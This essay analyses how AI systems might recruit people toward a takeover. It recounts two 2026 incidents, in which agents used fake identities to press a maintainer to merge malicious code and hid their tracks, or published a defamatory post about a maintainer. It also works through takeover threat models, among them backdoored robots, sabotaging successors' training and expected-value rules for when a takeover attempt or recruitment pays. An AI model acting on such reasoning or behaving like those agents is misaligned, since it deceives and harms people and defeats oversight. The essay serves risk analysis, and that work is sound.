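AI agents have also pressured people who had not asked to talk to them. In two well-documented cases from 2026, the target was a maintainer, a person who decides which changes go into a piece of open-source software. Anyone can read the code of such software and propose changes to it.

The more serious case happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Incident Report* (2026), researchers were testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge, in 122 runs on two simulated networks. They had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access, as was then common in such tests. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

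In the worst run, an agent wrote malicious code and proposed adding it to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in a secure sandbox.

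AISI discovered the agents' activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, but the agents had been acting beyond the task since 25 July. The people they approached had resisted them, but this had not led anyone to AISI. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

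The incident is strong evidence that current agents will invent people to influence a real one without being instructed to deceive, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent think it could not succeed without exceeding its limits, though agents also exceeded them in runs without that fault. According to the technical report quoted by Willison, it is also uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. Nearly everything known about the case comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American but plans an outside review by METR.

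The other maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, volunteers on matplotlib, a charting tool with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change, which was a small speed improvement on a task labelled as suitable for newcomers, according to Willison. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then looked through his past work and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Some of the post's claims were invented.

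Shambaugh did not give in. He replied publicly and wrote about the attack, and the agent later apologised. The attack became known at once because the agent had published the post under its own name and linked to it in the discussion. Shambaugh still thinks a similar attack could work today on a person with something to hide.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install, so no company could look up its owner. The owner eventually came forward, but anonymously. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh reports that the owner claimed to have given the agent very little guidance, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" that should not stand down. The owner's account cannot be checked. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 percent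 chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts written faster than a person could write them.

Both maintainers refused, but they are among the people best prepared to do so, since judging and rejecting strangers' proposals is a large part of their job. A tired clerk may be easier to pressure. The two cases also became public because something went visibly wrong. If another agent has obtained a small favor from someone who suspected nothing, that may have gone unreported.

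### The most overconfident system moves first

Failures like these could be useful to people if they come early enough. Some writers on AI risk expect them to, because among many hostile AI systems, the one that most overestimates its chances should act first. It would probably fail, which would alert everybody to the more careful ones.

A simple simulation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 AI systems secretly want to take over, and each would need ten years of preparation for a good chance of success. They don't know this, so each makes its own estimate. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years, and each system attacks after preparing for as long as it estimated. Most estimates are roughly right, but the first attack usually comes after about four years, because its timing depends on the lowest of the 1,000 estimates.

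In another version, new systems arrive over five years. Later systems need less preparation, with the time falling from ten years to one, and their estimates are more accurate. Across 10,000 simulated histories, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early. The weaker systems arrive first and are also worse at judging themselves.

The result depends on the number of separate estimates. With ten systems in the first version, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years, and with three there is a fair chance that it comes on time. This weakens the argument because the real number may be small. A company may run millions of copies of one model, but copies with the same training would tend to make the same mistake, so they are closer to one estimate than to millions. A few companies with a few models each might supply only a handful of separate estimates.

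The argument also assumes that the overconfident system attacks as soon as it thinks it has a good chance. A cautious AI could wait until it was nearly certain, so that it might succeed even if it had overestimated its chances, though it might then lose its chance to a newer model or a shutdown. If progress were very rapid, systems could go from harmless to unstoppable before any of them had tried and failed. And if takeover looked so difficult that even overconfident systems expected to need many decades, later and better systems could overtake them.

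Recruitment could make the first failures happen earlier. In the simulation, nobody sees anything until an attack begins, but an AI that needs people has to approach them while it is still preparing. A system that overrates its plan is also likely to overrate its cover story, and it may approach too many people or the wrong ones. AISI's agent did something similar on a small scale when it kept trying to get its code approved in a public discussion.

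People would then have to react. A clumsy attempt might lead a company to restrict its models, as AISI now plans to restrict internet access in its tests. But a laughable failure could persuade people that the danger is small. If more attempts failed, each more competent than the last, people would find it hard to keep believing that. A single failure in a test that its designers had misconfigured is much easier to dismiss.

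### A witness who saw only a scam

It is less clear that an AI's recruits would recognise that an AI was involved. Most people who get a strange offer online will suspect a human fraudster, because online fraud has long been common. The dishonest listings on RentAHuman were for things like account fraud and referral abuse, which are familiar human scams. Even the TaskRabbit worker who wondered whether he was dealing with a robot let the matter drop, and the public knows about the exchange because the testers recorded it.

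The formula needs one more number to allow for this. Let $r$ be the chance that a report leads someone to discover the AI behind the request. The chance that an AI stays undiscovered after approaching $N$ people is then

$$(1-pr)^N.$$

If one person in a hundred reports being approached and one report in a hundred leads back to the AI, the AI has a 95 percent chance of staying undiscovered after approaching 500 people and a 37 percent chance after approaching 10,000. Nobody has measured $r$, but the North Korean remote-work schemes, which continued for years after an official warning, suggest that it can stay small for a long time.

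These reports could be far more useful if someone combined them. One odd errand means little, but a marketplace can see that the same account has posted hundreds of them, and a bank can see where the money comes from. So $r$ should rise as a scheme grows, and the simple formula underestimates the risk of exposure for an AI that recruits thousands of people through the same few services.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning system for such signs, modelled on those that intelligence agencies use. Its indicators include manipulation of people, and it counts "recruiting human assistance" without permission as a way of acquiring resources. Its scale runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where human controls no longer work. Behaviour seen only in tests is level 1 and isolated incidents in ordinary use are level 2, which would put AISI's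 case at level 1 and Shambaugh's at level 2. But the institute also lists deliberate concealment as a sign of level 4, and AISI's agent tried to conceal its activity during a test, so a single number may be a poor summary of how worrying an incident is.

Companies that run AI models can keep a record of everything a model writes, which gives them an advantage over police investigating a human recruiter, whose private conversations disappear unless somebody saves them. After its alarm, AISI could go back through all 122 runs and find actions that no outsider had connected to it. A company could search its records for attempts to recruit people without waiting for a witness. But it would have to look, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the agents as they worked.

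The owner of MJ Rathbun had removed even this safeguard. The agent ran on its own machine and switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything it did. If an agent like that hired people for dull errands without attacking anyone in public, each company would see a few harmless-looking fragments of the conversation, and each helper would know about only one errand.

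## Power that depends on human cooperation

An AI that recruited enough people, managed them well and stayed unnoticed would have power only as long as those people kept working for it. Whether this would be a takeover depends on how the term is defined and how easily the people could stop working for it.

### Two meanings of takeover

Many AI insiders state their p(doom), a guess at the probability that AI causes an existential disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

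Karnofsky's test requires that people end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. In Cold Takes he accepts that AI might worsen misinformation or cause mass unemployment, but says that if these were his biggest worries, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries. He expects civilisation to survive a good deal of confusion, because it has been through world wars and large changes in values without seeming to come close to collapse.

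Kokotajlo's test is broader. He would call a conquest an AI takeover if the conquerors were doing what the AI wanted, even if it looked as if one group of people had conquered the rest. He imagines a very persuasive AI that gets people to conquer the world and fill it with paperclips, a stock example of a goal that no human shares, with only human soldiers, engineers and accountants doing the work.

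Kokotajlo's and Karnofsky's views differ over cases without violence, in which nearly everybody comes to follow an AI's wishes willingly. In Kokotajlo's story, everyone who resists the paperclip army presumably ends up dead or in captivity, so most of humanity has lost by Karnofsky's test too.

If a takeover means control that people cannot reverse, it is unclear whether an AI that people willingly obey has taken over. An AI could stay in power for centuries either because somebody would stop people from taking power back or because they no longer wanted to. But people who have only been persuaded can change their minds at any time, and the persuasion experiments suggest that they would, since the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size within five to ten months. An AI that ruled by persuasion alone would have to keep talking to everyone and stop rivals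 from doing the same.

Some writers on AI risk are not very worried about a peaceful takeover, such as one in which AIs obey the law and gradually earn most of the world's wealth. They are judging whether such a future would be bad, which leaves open whether people could get out of it.

### Persuasion tools

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considers whether AI could take over without general intelligence or goals of its own. He describes someone giving a persuasion tool a worldview or a set of aims, which the tool then uses to build a growing faction of committed people. In his extreme example, some people set up a tool as a joke to make others want paperclips, try it on themselves and find that it works. They decide to keep using it so that they won't drift back to their old values. They then set out to conquer the world, doing all the planning themselves.

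Kokotajlo calls this story very unrealistic. He does expect many people to use such tools to become firmer believers in their existing ideology, and he thinks even an effect of a few percentage points would matter a great deal to society. Everyone is wrong about something, so the tools would also strengthen people's mistakes. But he doesn't expect AI to drive the world insane. He thinks persuasion tools will improve gradually, defences will improve too, and people's collective ability to work out what is true will get worse, but not massively.

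The best objection is that this concern has little to do with AI in particular. Some ideas have always attracted more followers than others. When two sides compete for the same people, at least one gains by promoting the more attractive ideas, so those ideas are probably already in circulation. Better persuasion would help them spread, while a goal like making paperclips would lose to almost any of them. Anything else that changes how people argue, such as better education, also changes which ideas win.

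Kokotajlo agreed with much of this and said the subtitle had been a mistake. He replied that technology might change conditions faster than ideas can adapt, and that ideologies that controlled the technology platforms would have a significant advantage.

The objection seems right about the word "takeover". A tool without goals isn't trying to recruit anybody, so it isn't evidence that a deceptive AI could make up for its own lack of competence. The tools could still shorten the time people have to respond. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may come well before an AI takes control. A society that reasons badly and trusts nobody would make poor use of a period when deceptive AIs are still weak, even if those AIs never hired anyone.

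### The headquarters scenario

Karnofsky describes how AIs with human helpers might get from influence to force. In his scenario, several hundred million AI remote workers coordinate to overthrow humanity. Most of their servers are in a few places, which people could attack or switch off, so they need at least one "AI headquarters", a property they control where they can run servers and factories safely.

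The division of labor in the last two columns of the table is an inference from his account.

| Step | What happens | What people supply | What the AIs must have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Companies put AI to work throughout the economy because it pays | Chips, power, buildings and trust | Useful skills, and the patience to behave well |
| Recruit | Allies receive valuable inventions and advice on making money, then rent servers and buy property | Names, signatures and premises | Influence, and inventions worth having |
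| Earn | The headquarters makes money and buys more computers and property | Legal ownership and some services | Skill in finance and research |
| Build | Factories make robots and military equipment | Factory work, sometimes without knowing its purpose | Engineering, planning and inspection |
| Deter | The headquarters becomes dangerous enough that states hesitate to attack it | Political support, perhaps a government's protection | Working weapons, and a sense of how far it can go |
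| Attack | AIs around the world act together with the headquarters | Very little | Command of machines, and coordination with other AIs |

Influence is the main factor only in the recruiting step, and even there the AIs give their allies inventions in return, which a system good only at lying would not have. That step also depends less on people than it seems to. Cold Takes notes that customers can usually rent server time without appearing in person, and that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and send the money itself.

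When the attack came, people could still shut down any AI they saw taking part. But they would then struggle to get useful work out of their own servers and robots, while the headquarters kept all of its machines running. Before the attack, the authorities might see that the headquarters wanted independence and behaved unethically, but not know how large the threat was. The AIs could also spread across several sites, or hide on a company's own servers by faking evidence that they were doing their jobs.

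Karnofsky also describes a version of the scenario in which human-level AI is limited to a small share of the world's computers. A single AI breaks into a few servers, copies itself, recruits a few allies and earns money to rent more computers. From outside, it might look like an ordinary trading firm. Because the AI needs only a few allies, it avoids much of the risk of exposure that comes with approaching thousands of people, but it depends on hacking and on making money in competitive markets.

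Critics have attacked the later steps most. Complex hardware takes years to build, even for organisations that have built similar things before. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Defenders reply that a much more intelligent designer would need fewer experiments. That may be true of some machines, but it doesn't justify assuming the same of a whole army's equipment.

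Another criticism is that Napoleon and Hitler won followers partly through personal presence and past successes, which an AI on a screen might find hard to match. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him for everyone else's loyalty. Governments could freeze its money, and if it held territory openly, they could blockade it. The usual reply is that people without any title have often held power by influencing a ruler, though some lost that power when the ruler stopped listening to them.

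Managing the AI workers would also be a problem before the headquarters exists. If a trading company suddenly received a million new employees, it would need job descriptions, supervisors and a way to stop them from duplicating each other's work. Hundreds of millions of AI workers would need the same, although they might supervise one another. The company that built them might have only six months to two years before its rivals caught up, which is little time to turn research into products.

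Competition between the United States and China could give an AI something close to a headquarters without the AI having to recruit anyone. Each government might build protected AI sites with their own power supply, staffed by isolated people focused mainly on the other country. This is speculation, but it resembles the way organisations already give AI authority for their own reasons.

### Waiting instead of recruiting

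Karnofsky returned to the question in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. Asked whether an AI takeover would be easy or hard, he guesses that many of the obstacles would lie in coordination between AIs, for example at different companies. He thinks people would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

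He suggests that the ideal strategy for an AI at roughly human level would be to "do absolutely nothing". It would be helpful, harmless and honest, and people would put it in charge of more and more until it was writing nearly all their software. An open attack would be one of the worst strategies, because it would make people angry and more careful without giving the AI control. This AI would not need to recruit anyone, because its customers would build and run the economy around it, supplying everything it needs under the recruitment objection, including competence.

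Wiblin objected that a newer model with different goals might replace the patient one first. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the patient model a deadline. It might secretly interfere with the training of its successors so that they resembled it, or try to make deals with them. Karnofsky thinks people should worry most about such opportunities, which exist inside AI companies and require skill at AI research.

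He also suggests that an AI could tell many human friends, truthfully or plausibly, that people treat AIs unfairly, and later present its misbehaviour as a protest. By then it might have a small political movement on its side. The #keep4o campaign shows that some users would join such a movement, though as far as anyone knows, the model they were defending had not asked for their support.

Karnofsky thinks people overrate the danger of AI persuading strangers. He argues that a million extra scientists would greatly speed up a scientific field, but a million extra experts in persuasion would achieve very little. He points to political campaigns, which spend heavily but struggle to change votes. Later experiments, in 2026, found that AI can change small acts, such as signing petitions and donating, as well as opinions. But he had already allowed for large shifts in what people say about subjects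 they hadn't thought about, and his doubts were about behaviour that is hard to change.

His own threshold for danger is AI's ability at research and development. He finds it hard to imagine AIs taking over while they do research worse than a good human team, even if they have plenty of resources and help. If AIs match people at research and are also cheaper, faster and more numerous, he considers the situation very frightening. He explained on 80,000 Hours that people would start a conflict with AIs holding most of the resources and the advantage of defence, but that better technology has historically been able to overcome both. Inventing better technology is a skill the AI itself would have, and influence over untrained helpers would not provide it.

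### The people who keep the machines running

An AI that has won power through people still runs on machines that people maintain, and any of those people can decide to stop cooperating. Staff at power stations keep the electricity on, technicians replace failed parts in data centres, and factories make new chips with materials from many other firms.

Some of the people an AI depends on could stop it much faster than others. If operators cut the electricity, a data centre stops as soon as its backup power runs out. Withholding new chips takes much longer to have an effect. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody made replacements, about half would still be working after six and a half years. An AI with its own power supply could therefore lose the cooperation of chip makers and still have years to find an alternative.

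Rulers have always depended on other people's work, yet some have kept power for decades. An engineer who walks out alone loses his job and changes nothing else, so he has reason to walk out only if he expects enough others to join him. Undecided officers face the same problem in a coup. An AI that controlled people's communication channels could make such coordination harder.

Most workers can do their jobs without being loyal to whoever is in charge. Power station operators go to work because they are paid and because hospitals need electricity. If an AI held power through normal companies and ministries, workers might support it just by doing their jobs, and a general strike against it would hurt them too. Depending on human workers is most dangerous for an AI that people know to be hostile, because they would then have a reason to accept that harm. This dependence also gives an AI a reason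 not to become openly hostile, and perhaps to offer people something in return for their cooperation.

Independence matters even more for an AI that wants to kill everyone. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its author Michael Vermeer summarised the requirements in Scientific American. An AI would have to:

1. set itself the objective of causing extinction;
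2. take over whatever would do the killing, for example nuclear launch systems or chemical plants;
3. persuade people to help, and hide its actions long enough to succeed;
4. carry on without people to support it, since it would have to finish the job after society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer's team concluded that the project would fail if the AI lacked any of these. Persuading people is only one of the requirements, and it does not help meet the fourth, which is to manage without people, including those the AI has persuaded.

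These are requirements for extinction, though, and a takeover may need less. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement, and enslaved people can repair servers. An AI that kept them alive would need to guard them with machines or with human guards, who can also change their minds.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI which had gained control would have billions of years to carry out its plan, and could order some people to act against others, as governments have done in many genocides. This is a good answer to the claim that the AI must meet all four requirements at once, because it could take control first and become independent of people later. But the reply assumes that humans would not regain control, which is uncertain while the AI still needs them.

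### Getting people to build the replacements

A persuasive AI might use the people it recruits to end its dependence on them. In Karnofsky's scenario, people build many robots with hidden back doors that let the AIs take control. Some of the builders are allies of the AIs, and others help unwittingly. If the robots could run power stations and chip factories, they would replace the people who could still refuse to cooperate.

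Karnofsky gives no estimate of how long this would take, but it depends on how many capable robots exist at the start, how many the AI needs and how quickly their number doubles. If the world starts with 10,000 and an AI needs 100 million to replace the people who keep its machines running, the number has to double a little over 13 times. That takes more than 13 years if it doubles every year, and nearly seven if it doubles every six months. An AI that could manage with one million robots would need half as long. Both targets are guesses, and the required number could be smaller still if a few well-stocked sites were enough. But chipmaking relies on so many specialised suppliers that a small colony would probably have to live off its existing stock for a long time.

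People would see most of a robot buildup, because robot factories need land, electricity, metals and thousands of suppliers, and nobody can hide millions of robots. But the AI would not need to hide the robots if companies wanted to buy them anyway. It would need to hide only the back door in their software, which nobody could find by counting factories. People who inspected the software might find it, unless they relied on the same AI to do the inspecting.

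Getting people to build the robots therefore adds years in which human workers can still stop the project, though it gives them little reason to. It also takes a lot of competence, because the robots must work and the hidden controls must survive updates, repairs and customer testing. An AI that cannot keep a café supplied with bread would make little progress on this, however many people it had persuaded.

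### Acting now or waiting

An AI able to recruit people may still decide against using them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out the conditions that would make an attempted takeover rational for an AI. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, care about results in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful, and have incentives that favour the attempt. Recruitment makes the second condition harder to meet, because a plan that begins with finding helpers and ends with millions of robots takes too long to be useful to an AI that cares only about finishing this week's task.

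The incentives depend on the chance of success, how much the AI would gain by succeeding, how bad failure would be, how good its best peaceful alternative is, and how much it objects to the actions the plan requires. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $S$ the value of success to the AI, $F$ the value of failure, $B$ the value of the peaceful alternative and $K$ the strength of its objections. In a simple version, the AI attempts a takeover if

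$$pS + (1-p)F - K > B.$$

Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and the peaceful alternative at 40, and has no objections to the plan. It will then attempt the plan only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. If that chance is 30 percent alone and 50 percent with human helpers, it will go ahead only if it can recruit them. But suppose it can get helpers only by deceiving people, and its aversion to deception lowers the value of both success and failure by 20. It then needs a chance above 60 percent, so it will choose the peaceful alternative.

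Carlsmith argues that the classic warnings about AI mostly assume a system that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such a system need not worry about failing, and if it objects to one route, it can take another. An AI that depends on recruits has far fewer routes, and most of them involve deceiving, paying or pressuring people. Even imperfect training against these tactics could therefore block much of what it might try. It could still recruit honestly, but its helpers would then know what they were helping with.

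The choice between acting and waiting also depends on how long the AI expects to keep running. Suppose an AI cares only about taking over and has a 5 percent chance of succeeding if it acts alone today. If it is still running in a year, it will have a 60 percent chance, because people will have given it more responsibility. But it is only 50 percent likely to be running then, so waiting gives it a 30 percent chance overall. Even if helpers would raise its chance today to 20 percent, waiting would still give it the better chance.

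Helpers might do more for the AI by keeping a copy running somewhere. If that raised its chance of surviving the year to 80 percent, waiting would give it a 48 percent chance of success. But if recruiting helpers carried a 30 percent risk of exposure that permanently ended its chances, the figure would fall to about 34 percent, barely better than waiting without them. Karnofsky's advice to the imaginary AI to do nothing suspicious follows from numbers like these.

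An AI that is about to be replaced has different incentives. If it has only a 10 percent chance of surviving the year, waiting gives it a 6 percent chance of success, while acting today with human helpers gives it a 20 percent chance. So a model facing replacement has the strongest incentive to recruit people, and it is likely to act early and fail.

### What could happen to the safe period

Suppose AI systems become good liars in year 0, good managers in year 4 and physically self-sufficient in year 10. Under the timing argument, people would then have ten years to study weak deceivers. Recruitment could affect those years in three ways.

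The gap closes if an AI can get everything else it needs through influence alone. It would have to win over competent managers or take control of working institutions, judge their advice without understanding their work, and avoid exposure for long enough. It would also have to stay in power while people still ran the power stations, or get people to build its robots very quickly. The first takeover could then come in year 1 or 2. This outcome requires the most assumptions, and in the closest cases, such as the fraud against Arup and the North Korean remote workers, outsiders gained money and access but not control.

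The gap narrows if people supply some of what the AI lacks. An AI might hire firms for transport and construction, use helpers' names on leases and bank accounts, and have a few skilled recruits correct its worst mistakes. It would still have to learn a good deal of planning and engineering itself, but it could make a serious attempt in, say, year 7 instead of year 10. This only requires people's help to be a partial substitute for the AI's own competence, as in the earlier formula with $r$ near 0. People would have less time than the timing argument implies, and the systems they studied in that time would be more dangerous, because they could already steal money and hire help.

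If a good manager can get people to do almost any physical work, the obstacle for an AI is managerial skill rather than robotics. The date of a takeover then depends on when an AI can plan a long project, notice failures and repair them. In the example, that happens in year 4, and by Kokotajlo's broad test a takeover through people could follow soon afterwards. If a takeover instead requires the AI to be independent of people, and people need another three years to build its robots, the date is year 7. During those three years the AI would already be powerful, but people could still refuse to work for it.

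This third possibility also changes what people should measure. Slow progress in robots would be poor evidence of safety, and so would an AI's failure to persuade a wary stranger. Tests of whether AI systems can run a business, direct a research team or recover from a missed delivery would give better evidence of how much time is left. If Amodei is right that abilities are advancing fairly uniformly, AI systems might learn to manage well only months, rather than years, after they learn to deceive well, so moving the gap would be nearly the same as closing it.
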